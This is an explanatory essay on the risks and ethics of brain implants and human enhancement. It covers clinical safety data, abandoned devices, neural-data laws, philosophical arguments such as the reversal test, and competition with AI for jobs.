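Telepresence on the Moon is still possible. Astronauts at a base could operate robots in nearby craters that are too cold or steep for people to enter, and relay satellites could let them operate robots farther away. But a crew in lunar orbit now has no station to work from, and the Moon would have been the easiest place to test operating robots from orbit before trying it at Mars.

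### Knowledge or going in person

People who disagree about astronauts often disagree about what exploring means. The Space Review points out that earlier explorers had to go to a place to see it or act in it. Cameras and robots now let people do both from a distance. The scientists who drove Spirit and Opportunity from California spent each day searching, testing and asking questions about a place nobody had seen before, and were convinced they were exploring.

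If exploring means gaining knowledge, sending people is only one way to do it. The Space Review concludes that the practical purpose of human spaceflight may be to bring a human brain close enough to avoid the communication delay with Earth. An astronaut controlling a good robot from orbit might have a more vivid experience of Mars than one on the surface in a bulky suit. But if a rover could judge for itself what matters, there would be no scientific reason to keep a person nearby.

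If exploring means going in person, only people on the surface, altered or not, can do it, no matter how good machines become. A drone can photograph the summit of Everest, but people still want to climb it. The Space Review accepts that robots cannot spread the human species to other worlds. Someone who values going for its own sake can reasonably dismiss comparisons of cost per discovery. But they then need another reason for taxpayers to fund the trip, because on present evidence the same money would buy more science if spent on robots.

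## What are the risks to people with brain implants, and what does the law protect?

Surgeons have put electrodes into people's brains for decades, so some of the possible harm from merging with AI is already documented. Saver and Saver (2026) say in *Neural Implants* that fewer than 200 people have received permanent brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) that restore some control over movement. That is too few to show how common rare complications are, so doctors also look at older implants, such as those used for deep brain stimulation (DBS), which treats Parkinson's disease and tremor by passing current through electrodes deep in the brain.

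### Bleeding, infection and repeat operations

One of the longest safety records comes from BrainGate, a US research programme whose electrodes connect by wire to a socket on the skull. Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*, followed 14 paralysed people for a total of 12,203 days, or 33.4 years. They counted 68 harmful events related to the device or surgery, about half of them skin problems around the socket or incision. Six were serious, which gives

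6 / 33.4 ≈ 0.18 serious events per person per year

or about one for every five and a half years of use. Two people had seizures four days after surgery. Another, who had stopped taking blood thinners for the operation, developed a clot in his lungs. A fourth had prolonged seizures more than 18 months after surgery, and his doctors never found the cause. All four recovered from these events.

None of the 14 people in the trial had an infection inside the skull, and none died or became permanently more disabled because of the device. But even if each person's risk of such an infection were 19 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 14 people (0.81¹⁴), so these results alone cannot rule out quite a high risk.

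Experience with DBS suggests the true risk is much lower. In large studies that Rubin and colleagues cite, 3 to 5 per cent of DBS patients had infections, and up to half of those patients needed hardware removed. Among 1,714 people who had DBS for tremor, 2.4 per cent had bleeding and 2.3 per cent had seizures. For electrodes on the brain's surface, *Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, gives a risk of 1 to 3 per cent for infection and up to 4 per cent for bleeding that causes symptoms. However, Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) warn in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* against applying such rates directly to BCIs, because the devices and patients differ.

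Removing an implant also has risks. In one BrainGate participant, surgeons found a piece of brain tissue about 5 millimetres wide stuck to the electrodes they had removed. In another, they left some wire behind because digging further was unsafe. Neither person suffered noticeable harm.

Repeat operations matter particularly to people who want to keep pace with AI, since they might want better electrodes every few years. If each operation carried the 2.4 per cent risk of bleeding seen with DBS, five operations would carry a combined risk of

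1 − 0.976⁵ ≈ 11 per cent

This may be too high, because most BCI electrodes don't go as deep and surgeons could sometimes replace only the electronics.

### Why a healthy person has less reason to accept the risk

As Bostrom argued, a healthy person would need a much larger benefit than a severely disabled patient to justify the risks of brain surgery. BrainGate researchers told participants to expect no personal benefit, and justified the risk by how the trial might help other paralysed people.

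The safety record is also less informative about the risks to healthy people than it seems. BrainGate's electrodes go into the part of the brain that controls movement. Its participants were already so weak that a slight further weakening might have gone unnoticed, whereas a pianist or surgeon could notice it at once.

Adults who choose risky operations for reasons other than health, such as cosmetic surgery, can usually see what the operation has done for other people, but nobody can yet show a healthy buyer what an enhancement implant would do for them.

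### Rita Leggett's implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy whom researchers also call Patient R, received an experimental implant from NeuroVista in 2010, when she was 49. Electrodes on her brain detected signs of a coming seizure, and a device she carried warned her in time to take a drug that prevented it. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that she had been having about three seizures a month and had none during the two-year trial. She could drive and go out alone, and she came to think of the implant as part of herself.

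Then NeuroVista ran out of money. Leggett wanted to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. The company refused because the device contained proprietary components, according to New Atlas' *Brain implants are going obsolete, like old phones. What happens next?* Surgeons removed it in 2013, and her seizures returned. For *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Gilbert, Ienca and Cook interviewed a trial participant over six years and reported lasting trauma from the removal. They believe the removal may have infringed the patient's rights.

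Leggett did not want the implant removed, but the company had few good alternatives. Kenneally (2021) reports in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* that the people around Leggett were sympathetic and let her keep the implant as long as possible. The company would no longer have existed to help if a wire had broken or the site had become infected, and the battery was designed to last only three years. Permission to keep the implant would have been of little use to her without someone to maintain it.

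Not everyone in the trial wanted to keep their implant. Hannah Galvin's warned her of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, most of which she had not known about. She became depressed and was relieved when surgeons took it out. Such different reactions make it hard to get proper consent in advance. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper, argues that a BCI can become part of its user's sense of self, so a person may agree to a later removal without being able to know what it will mean to them.

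### When the company stops supporting the device

A company can also stop supporting an implant that is still in someone's body. Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people a crude perception of light and dark. More than 350 people had one, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, and the company began to phase it out in 2019. In March 2020 it announced it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees. Science Friday recounts that one user, Barbara Campbell, was changing trains in the New York subway when her implant beeped and shut down. According to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*, users had to choose between keeping a device that nobody would repair and having surgery to remove it.

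Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) argue that trial participants who benefit from an implant should have guaranteed access to it afterwards, including maintenance and replacement parts. Saver and Saver agree that US law gives abandoned users little help, but worry that heavy obligations could discourage companies from running trials. They suggest that companies set aside money for support before a trial begins, and that the industry adopt common standards so one company's parts work with another's. Money set aside in advance seems the most useful of these protections, because a legal claim against a bankrupt company may recover nothing.

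### What brain data can reveal

Brain recordings can reveal some private thoughts, but only in limited conditions. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied four people with electrodes in parts of the brain that control speech. When they imagined saying words, their brain activity was similar to when they tried to say them aloud, but weaker. Three of them imagined saying sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, and the decoder, which translates brain activity into words, got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it got 26 to 54 per cent wrong for the two people who tried it. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could also pick up some inner speech, so a device might reveal inner speech even if it wasn't designed to.

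Kunz and colleagues then tested whether a decoder could pick up participants' thoughts when they hadn't been asked to speak silently. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. A decoder restricted to number words produced rising numbers as they counted, which suggests it was detecting silent counting. Another participant memorised sequences of arrows, and her brain activity revealed the directions more clearly when she remembered them as words than when she pictured them. But when participants thought freely about a question, such as their favourite food, the decoded sentences were mostly gibberish.

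The researchers tested two safeguards. The first trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. This blocked inner speech without making the decoding of attempted speech less accurate, but they tested it only on recordings. The second kept the decoder locked until the user imagined a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly identified whether she had imagined the keyword 98.75 per cent of the time, which corresponds to one error in 80 trials. Both safeguards protect against accidental decoding, but a company or government that controlled the software could switch them off.

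Consumer EEG headsets reveal much less. They can roughly indicate sleep, drowsiness or attention, and sometimes detect signs of illness, but they cannot decode a wearer's sentences. The ethicist Marcello Ienca told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that advertisers now infer people's intentions from their behaviour, whereas brain data would let them look "straight into the source". For now, advertisers can probably learn more from a person's searches and purchases than from a headset, but recordings kept for years may reveal more as decoders improve.

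A wireless implant also creates a security risk. An intruder might copy recordings, block the user's commands or, if the device stimulates the brain, change the stimulation. Since 2023 US law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. Users lose this protection if the company closes and nobody issues updates.

### Can anyone get approval for an enhancement implant?

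In the United States, complex new implants usually fall into the FDA's highest risk class, and their makers must show in clinical trials that the devices are reasonably safe and effective. NeuroPace, for example, spent 16 years and more than $315 million getting its epilepsy implant approved. Devices that closely resemble one already on the market can often avoid new trials.

The legal definition of a medical device includes products meant to affect how the body works, so an enhancement implant would need FDA approval too. No law bars the FDA from approving one, but the agency has to weigh the risks against a probable benefit to health. Saver and Saver doubt that it is equipped to judge enhancement. Its reviews focus on harms such as bleeding and infection, but people would disagree about how much a better memory is worth, and widespread use could affect people without implants.

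Enhancement might therefore begin with implants approved for medical use. Once the FDA approves an implant for paralysis, doctors can generally use it for other purposes, although the company cannot advertise those uses. Any resulting harm might be hard to detect, because manufacturers and hospitals have to report serious problems to the FDA but individual doctors and patients do not.

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies check high-risk devices before companies can sell them. EU law explicitly covers brain stimulators with no medical purpose if they send currents or magnetic fields through the skull. It puts these stimulators in the highest risk class and allows only risks consistent with a high level of health protection. The law does not clearly cover an implant that only reads signals from a healthy person's brain.

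China's medical-products regulator also puts brain implants in its highest risk class. In 2026 it approved one that helps people with spinal injuries grasp objects using a powered glove. Chinese ethics guidance from 2024 gives priority to restoring lost abilities, but allows limited research on enhancement if the benefits are clear and supervision is strict. The guidance is advice to researchers and doesn't give companies a way to sell enhancement implants.

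### Laws on brain data

In 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and information obtained from it. It binds the state directly, and people can also rely on it in court against private companies.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, took the US company Emotiv to court after buying one of its EEG headsets. The company stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without paying for a licence. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymized data before using it for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and held that research use required his specific consent. It also told the health and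 customs authorities to check whether the headset complied with Chilean rules. The judgment binds only the parties, but other companies have reason to consider it.

In the United States, federal health-privacy law covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not companies that sell headsets directly to the public. At least four states have extended their privacy laws to neural data.

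| State | Whom the law binds | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Organisations that handle many residents' data | Consent, if the data are for identifying people |
| California (2025) | Businesses above certain size limits | People can limit how a business uses and shares the data |
| Montana (2025) | Companies offering neurotechnology to consumers | Express consent to collect and share the data |
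| Connecticut (2026) | Businesses that handle residents' sensitive data | Consent, for signals from the brain and spinal cord |

The MIND Act, a federal bill that three senators introduced in September 2025, would require the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend rules. It would not itself restrict what companies do with the data.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and advises against non-medical use in children and against using brain data to monitor employees' productivity. Member states must submit the recommendation to their own authorities but don't have to turn it into law. It doesn't bind companies, and individuals can't sue under it.

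### Do people need new rights?

Supporters of "neurorights" think that existing law leaves the mind exposed. In 2017 Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Their case is roughly this:

1. Privacy law developed mainly to protect what people have said, done or recorded, but a BCI could pick up a thought they had chosen not to express.
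2. Bodily integrity mainly protects people from physical interference, but stimulation could change someone's mood or desires without injuring them.
3. People therefore need rights that protect the mind itself.

Critics reply that existing rights already cover the mind. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, which its court interprets to include psychological integrity, and international law gives freedom of thought absolute protection. EU data-protection law covers brain recordings from any identifiable person. Critics also fear that vague new rights would cause confusion, or weaken existing rights by implying that those never covered the mind. A right to psychological continuity, for instance, might be an argument against an implant like Leggett's, which she said had made her a new person.

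Leggett's case gives some support to the critics. Gilbert and colleagues appealed to an existing right when they argued that removing her implant was wrong: the protection of "physical and mental integrity" in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter did not apply in Australia, but a new right added to it would not have applied there either.

Supporters have a stronger case on data, because general privacy rights did not stop companies from claiming broad access to people's brain recordings. The US states have begun to address this by amending ordinary privacy laws rather than creating a new human right. Specific duties, such as asking for consent or deleting a file, are easier to enforce because a court can tell whether a company carried them out much more readily than whether it respected someone's psychological continuity.

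## Is it right to enhance people because of competition from AI?

The law can settle who may sell an implant and how they may use its data, but not whether anyone should want one. Philosophers were debating that question long before AI could do much office work, and most of them were considering enhancement that people choose freely. Their best-known objections do not show that it is wrong for an adult to choose a modest enhancement. The case against enhancement is stronger when people enhance themselves because they expect to lose their jobs otherwise.

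### Dignity and the duty to children

Bioconservatives want to restrict technologies that change human nature, often because they think enhancement would destroy human dignity. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies that the word has two meanings. It can mean moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, or it can mean excellence, which some people have more of than others. He argues roughly as follows:

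1. Dignity in either sense depends on what someone is and could become, not on their ancestry or how they got their abilities.
2. "Posthumans", whose abilities would far exceed anyone's today, could deserve respect and live admirably.
3. Enhancement therefore need not cost anyone their dignity.

Bostrom says a hunter-gatherer might already regard us as posthuman because we read, drive and live three times as long. He also accuses bioconservatives of a double standard, arguing that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it for fear that the children would feel programmed. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom*, which discusses his later writing on dignity, objects that he draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai but ignores Kolnai's warnings against a posthuman world. Bostrom's argument shows only that enhanced people could have dignity, and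 whether they would have it depends on which changes people made.

Julian Savulescu argues that parents should choose the child who can expect the best life. He reasons that some genes unrelated to disease affect how well a life goes, and that parents have reason to want their child's life to go well. He counts genes for intelligence among these, and would allow selection even if it increased social inequality. In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that having a reason to do something is not the same as being obliged to do it. Even the best parents don't do everything they think would be best for their children. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (2009), Savulescu and Kahane describe a "significant moral reason" to choose such a child, which other reasons can outweigh.

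That weaker principle is plausible, but following it requires predicting what will make a life go well. If AI does most mental work by the time a child grows up, high intelligence may raise their income less than it would today.

### Human nature and equal rights

Francis Fukuyama's 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future* gives the main political objection:

1. People have equal rights because they share an essential human quality, which he calls "Factor X".
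2. Biotechnology could change that quality in some people and not in others.
3. Those people might then claim higher rights, and there would no longer be a shared basis for treating everyone as equals.

Bostrom replies that societies already give equal rights to people with very different abilities. Western countries extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to people who were not white, without taking it from anyone else. He also points out that the tallest 90 per cent of people could in principle enslave the shortest 10 per cent. They don't, which suggests that a well-organised society can hold together despite differences in power.

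Bostrom's reply is good where the differences between enhanced and unenhanced people are small. But in his historical examples, powerful people gave rights to people with less power. Fukuyama fears that the enhanced would have the power, and that everyone else would depend on their goodwill. Bostrom partly accepts this in the extreme case, since he says anyone who creates a being able to take over the planet must make sure it is humane. Fukuyama's objection is therefore much stronger against merging with a superintelligence than against slightly improving someone's memory.

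### Designed children and unchosen gifts

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries that people who learn their parents designed their genes might feel less free to choose their own lives, and might not see themselves as the equals of those who designed them. Teenagers can argue with their upbringing and reject it, which they can't do with their genes.

Bostrom answers that children whose parents chose their genes are as free as children whose genes were left to chance, and that health and intelligence usually give people more options. Critics in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children conceived through IVF would suffer severe psychological damage when they found out. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) opposes enhancement but finds the appeal to autonomy unpersuasive, because no child chooses their own genes and the argument doesn't apply to adults who alter themselves.

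Sandel's own objection concerns the attitude behind enhancement:

1. People's talents are partly gifts, not just the result of their own efforts.
2. Parents who accept a child as a gift learn humility and sympathy. Sandel borrows the theologian William F. May's phrase "openness to the unbidden".
3. Designing a child expresses a drive to master what parents should accept.
4. So enhancement harms the relationship between parent and child even if it is safe and available to everyone.

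Sandel allows medicine, because healing lets a child's natural abilities flourish. Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, denies that there is any "Promethean sin" in enhancement. Sandel admits that parents' duty to develop their children's talents complicates his case. His case is also weakened because enhancement would leave a great deal to chance. Parents who choose among embryos only shift the odds, and still can't know what kind of child they will have.

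The objection also fits poorly with enhancement as a response to AI. Someone who gets an implant to keep their job is adapting to a change that other people imposed on them, not trying to master nature. A different remark of Sandel's, about growth hormone, applies much better. He asks whether anyone wants to live in a society where parents "feel compelled to spend a fortune" to make healthy children slightly taller.

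### Moderate and radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts some enhancement but thinks there should be a limit. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he distinguishes moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or near the present human range, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Much of what people care about, such as their friendships and sporting achievements, matters to them because they have human abilities. A radically enhanced person might find these things trivial. They might have other pleasures, but Agar thinks people have little reason now to give up what they value for a life they can't identify with.

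Bostrom and Ord (2006) reply in *The Reversal Test* that children also grow into adults with very different minds, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. The comparison helps, but a child has no settled career or marriage to lose and grows up to join adults who already live that way.

Agar's distinction creates a problem for people who want to keep pace with AI. Moderate enhancement is easier to justify but would not let anyone match a superintelligence. Radical enhancement might, but it is much harder to show that it would be good for the person. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to match a superintelligence.

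### How the reversal test works

Bostrom and Ord suspect that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. They cite a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those who already had reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their own service, and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

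The reversal test is meant to expose this bias. Suppose that a safe, affordable treatment could raise everyone's IQ by 10 points:

1. Ask an opponent whether the treatment would have bad consequences overall. Suppose they say yes, because cleverer people would get bored more easily and invent worse weapons.
2. Ask whether it would be good to lower everyone's IQ by 10 points instead. Almost everyone says no.
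3. The opponent now believes that the present level is better than either alternative. If W(x) is how well society does at an average IQ of x, they believe that W(100) > W(110) and W(100) > W(90).
4. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a coincidence if people were already at one. The opponent has to explain why they are.
5. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

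Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations. The first is that evolution has already produced the best level of intelligence. But evolution favoured traits that helped people have children in a world without reading or mathematics, when the extra food a larger brain needs was harder to get. The second is that change takes money and effort, since schools, for example, would need new curricula. They reply that society would do this work only once and keep the benefits.

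The third explanation is that the consequences are too uncertain. But they could include unexpected benefits, and cleverer people might also prevent disasters. Bostrom and Ord imagine a group of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The group could hardly have foreseen literature or science. The last explanation is that nobody has a duty to create better-off people. But enhancement can also benefit people who already exist, and few of them would think it harmless to eat lead paint and become less intelligent.

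A second version, the double reversal test, deals with the drawbacks of change more directly. In it, poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, so doctors give people a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for the loss. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become cleverer than they were at the start. If people should not poison the water again to prevent this, Bostrom and Ord say, it is hard to see why the same rise in intelligence would be bad without the poison.

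The reversal test doesn't always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings, so it is reasonable to leave height alone. Sandel may also pass the test, because he seems to think parents should have less control over their children than they do now.

### Where the reversal test fails

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way for opponents of enhancement to meet the reversal test's burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they claim. Jacob Nebel (2015) argues that preferring the status quo can be rational. If it is reasonable to cherish something valuable and not swap it for something slightly better, people may reasonably feel this way about human life as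 it is.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less informative about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. They also acknowledge that it is weaker where equality is at stake. If everyone has the same income, making one person richer or poorer creates inequality, so the present level is a peak in that respect.

The result of the reversal test also depends on what is measured. To test an enhancement that only rich people could afford, Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. Few people would say yes. But someone who worries about inequality may object to the power that the enhancement would bring, and may well think the rich should have less power than they do now, in which case they pass the test. Similarly, besides raising intelligence, an implant involves surgery and dependence on its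 maker, and the reversal test does little to show whether those are worth accepting.

Finally, the bioethicist Søren Holm and others argue that enhancement loses its benefit once everyone has it. Bostrom and Ord find this puzzling, and they are right that a new medicine would help people no matter how clever their neighbours were. But Holm's argument holds for goods that depend on rank, such as a place at a famous university or a job that only one applicant can get.

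### When two workers would both be better off without implants

Suppose Ana and Ben compete for a bonus of $10,000. They are equally good at their jobs, so each has an even chance, worth $5,000 on average. A worker with an implant would certainly beat one without. The implant costs its owner $3,000, including the surgical risk. The table shows what each would gain in thousands of dollars, with Ana's result first.

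| | Ben has no implant | Ben gets an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has no implant | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Ana gets an implant | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ana does better with an implant whether Ben has none (7 against 5) or has one (2 against 0). Ben reasons in the same way, so both get implants. They then have the same chances as before, but each has paid $3,000, so both would prefer that neither had an implant.

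The result changes if the implant also makes people more productive. Let V be the bonus, c the cost of the implant and g the extra amount a worker earns from being more productive. Each will choose an implant if g + V/2 is greater than c, but both end up worse off if g is less than c. They are therefore in a trap when

c − V/2 < g < c

With these figures, that is the case whenever g is below $3,000. If g were $4,000, each would end up with $6,000, and the competition would have pushed both towards something good for them.

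It also matters who keeps the gain. If an implant added $4,000 to a worker's output but the employer kept three-quarters of it, the worker would get only $1,000. If the implant cost the worker more than $1,000 but less than $4,000, society would be richer but the worker would be worse off than without it. Other people may also benefit. If implants helped scientists cure a disease, even the rivals they beat could be glad of the cure.

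A tax on implants could get Ana and Ben out of the trap. In the original table, an implant leaves each worker $2,000 better off whatever the other does, so a tax of more than $2,000 would remove the incentive to get one. Sandel suggests a similar tax on people who buy extra height, to compensate those who become relatively shorter. A tax on implants would be hard to sustain if workers in other countries could compete for the same jobs without paying it.

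Competition from AI can change the payoffs in the table. If an AI would take both jobs from workers without implants, Ana and Ben would each get nothing by agreeing not to have implants and $2,000 by having them, so implants would be better for both. But this holds only if a person with an implant does the job better than the AI alone, and there is little evidence that implants would achieve this. If the AI took the jobs anyway, Ana and Ben would each lose $3,000 as well as their jobs.

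### Is consent under this pressure free?

Consent given under pressure can still be valid. A patient who will die without an operation can freely agree to it. Philosophers usually distinguish hard circumstances from coercion, in which someone threatens to make a person worse off than they have a right to be. An employer who tells staff to get an implant or lose their jobs is making a threat, but one who promotes the best performers is not, even if only people with implants get promoted.

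Some laws already forbid this kind of coercion. In 2006 Wisconsin banned anyone from requiring another person to have a microchip implanted, and California followed soon afterwards. Lawmakers had tracking chips in mind, but similar laws could cover brain implants. They would not help Ana and Ben, because nobody is ordering them to do anything.

Erler and Müller think compulsory brain surgery would violate bodily integrity, but find it less obvious that an employer would be wrong to require headsets that monitor attention. They compare this to compulsory training. But they also worry that workers might feel oppressively surveilled, and that the headsets could discourage mind-wandering, which seems to help people think creatively. They say pay should depend on how well people work, not on how attentive they look. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a training course ends and doesn't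 keep sending the employer information about a worker's brain.

Consent is most doubtful when the seller of an enhancement helped create the pressure to buy it. Musk and Altman are each involved with both an AI company and a BCI company. If such companies one day sold implants to people whose jobs their AI was taking, they would profit from both the job losses and the supposed remedy. Buying an implant could still be a reasonable choice, but the buyer's agreement would not show that the arrangement was fair. Their choice would not be strong evidence that they wanted the implant unless they had a decent alternative, such as an income while they retrained.

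They would also need to be able to change their mind. An implant is harder to give up than a job, especially if the employer paid for the implant and its upkeep.

### AI advisers as an alternative

Erler and Müller expect AI advisers to improve people's decisions sooner than merging with machines could. Their examples are virtual assistants, software that helps doctors diagnose patients, and automated financial advisers, all of which predate today's chatbots. They also discuss proposals for a "moral AI adviser". One version would work out what a user's own values imply in a particular situation and recommend what to do. Another would ask questions, as Socrates did, to make the user think harder.

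The main worry is that people who rely on such advice will lose the ability to reason for themselves. Erler and Müller think how much this matters depends on the subject. Someone who lets an adviser manage their retirement savings and never learns much about investing has done nothing wrong. But someone who always follows a machine's moral advice, and can only repeat its explanation, has failed to develop an important part of themselves. The Socratic adviser largely avoids this problem. A company might also design its adviser to favour its own interests, so Erler and Müller suggest certification, which Norway has begun to use for automated financial advice.

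They conclude that the case for a real merger with AI will probably grow as AI makes people obsolete in more activities, including moral reasoning. That follows for someone who cares mainly about performance. It is less clear for someone who values working out moral questions themselves, because an implant that supplied the answers would take that activity away just as an external adviser would.

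### Would enhancement spread power or concentrate it?

Musk hopes that implants will stop governments and large companies from monopolising intelligence. Critics expect the rich to buy implants first and increase their advantage. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Neuralink expected to charge insurers about $40,000 for its implant, roughly two-thirds of what a typical full-time American worker earns in a year. Insurers may pay for a paralysed patient, but they have little reason to pay for a healthy person.

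The price of enhancements may fall, and Bostrom and Ord point out that reading was once limited to elites. It would not have been better if nobody had learned to read until everyone could. But a temporary lead in enhancement could grow if it helped people pay for the next improvement. Suppose each upgrade raises a person's output by 10 per cent. When one person has had one upgrade and another has had none, the first produces 1.1 times as much as the second. When they have had ten and five, the first produces about 1.6 times as much (1.1¹⁰ / 1.1⁵). Public funding could prevent this, and Bostrom and Ord think that making an enhancement affordable through public healthcare might be better than leaving it to the market.

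Even cheap implants would leave a few companies in control if they all relied on those companies' models. People can still read after they leave school, but a company could withdraw the model an implant relies on or raise its price.

Implants would therefore spread power only if ordinary people could afford them, choose among competing AI models and keep using the device if its maker shut down. All of this is possible, but the companies have little commercial reason to provide it.

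### Changing people or changing the work

Many disability scholars object to the assumption that having fewer physical abilities makes a person's life worse. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability by itself is a difference, like being left-handed, and that much of the harm comes from how society treats disabled people. Others say that selecting against disability sends a hurtful message about people who already have it. Savulescu and Kahane reply by defining a disability as a condition that tends to make someone's life go worse in their circumstances. This reply is fair for conditions that cause constant pain, but less convincing where a ramp or a more flexible employer would remove most of the disadvantage.

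Under this definition, if competition with AI led most jobs to require an implant, not having one could itself be a disability. The disability scholar Gregor Wolbring has long warned that enhancement would create a new group of disabled people, those who couldn't afford it. Disability campaigners have often demanded changing the workplace rather than the worker, and that solution would apply here too.

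The Vatican has reached a similar conclusion from religious premises. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments published in January 2025, warns against valuing people for the work they can do, because their dignity comes from God, not their skills. It also says that AI often forces workers to adapt to the speed of machines, when machines should support workers. In May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

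People who don't believe in God can accept much of this, since many secular philosophers also think that a person's worth doesn't depend on their abilities. This view is a strong reason not to make enhancement a condition of earning a living, though it is not a reason to forbid an adult from choosing it. But employers who adapted the work to people might lose business to those who relied on AI, so putting the principle into practice would probably require laws or public money.

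### What the public thinks

In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about the widespread use of computer chips in the brain that would let healthy people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13 per cent thought this would be a good idea for society, while 56 per cent called it a bad idea and 31 per cent weren't sure. 78 per cent said they would not want an implant themselves. About six in ten expected that people would feel pressure to get the implants if they became common. The survey took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, so fear of losing work to AI may have changed some minds since.

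Opinion on embryo screening depends heavily on its purpose. In a survey of 1,435 Americans that Furrer and colleagues published in 2024, 77 per cent approved of using it to predict physical illness, but only 36 per cent approved of using it to predict behavioural traits.

Fewer people object when they are asked about a personal advantage. In a survey published by Meyer and colleagues in 2023, more than 6,800 Americans imagined that they were already having IVF and that free embryo screening would raise their child's chance of getting into one of the top 100 universities from 3 to 5 per cent. About 38 per cent said they would probably use it, compared with 28 per cent for gene editing and 68 per cent for a course to prepare the child for the entrance test. People were more willing to use these services when told that nine in ten others would do so than when told that one in ten would. The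 effect was modest, but it is what one would expect if some people want enhancement mainly to avoid falling behind.
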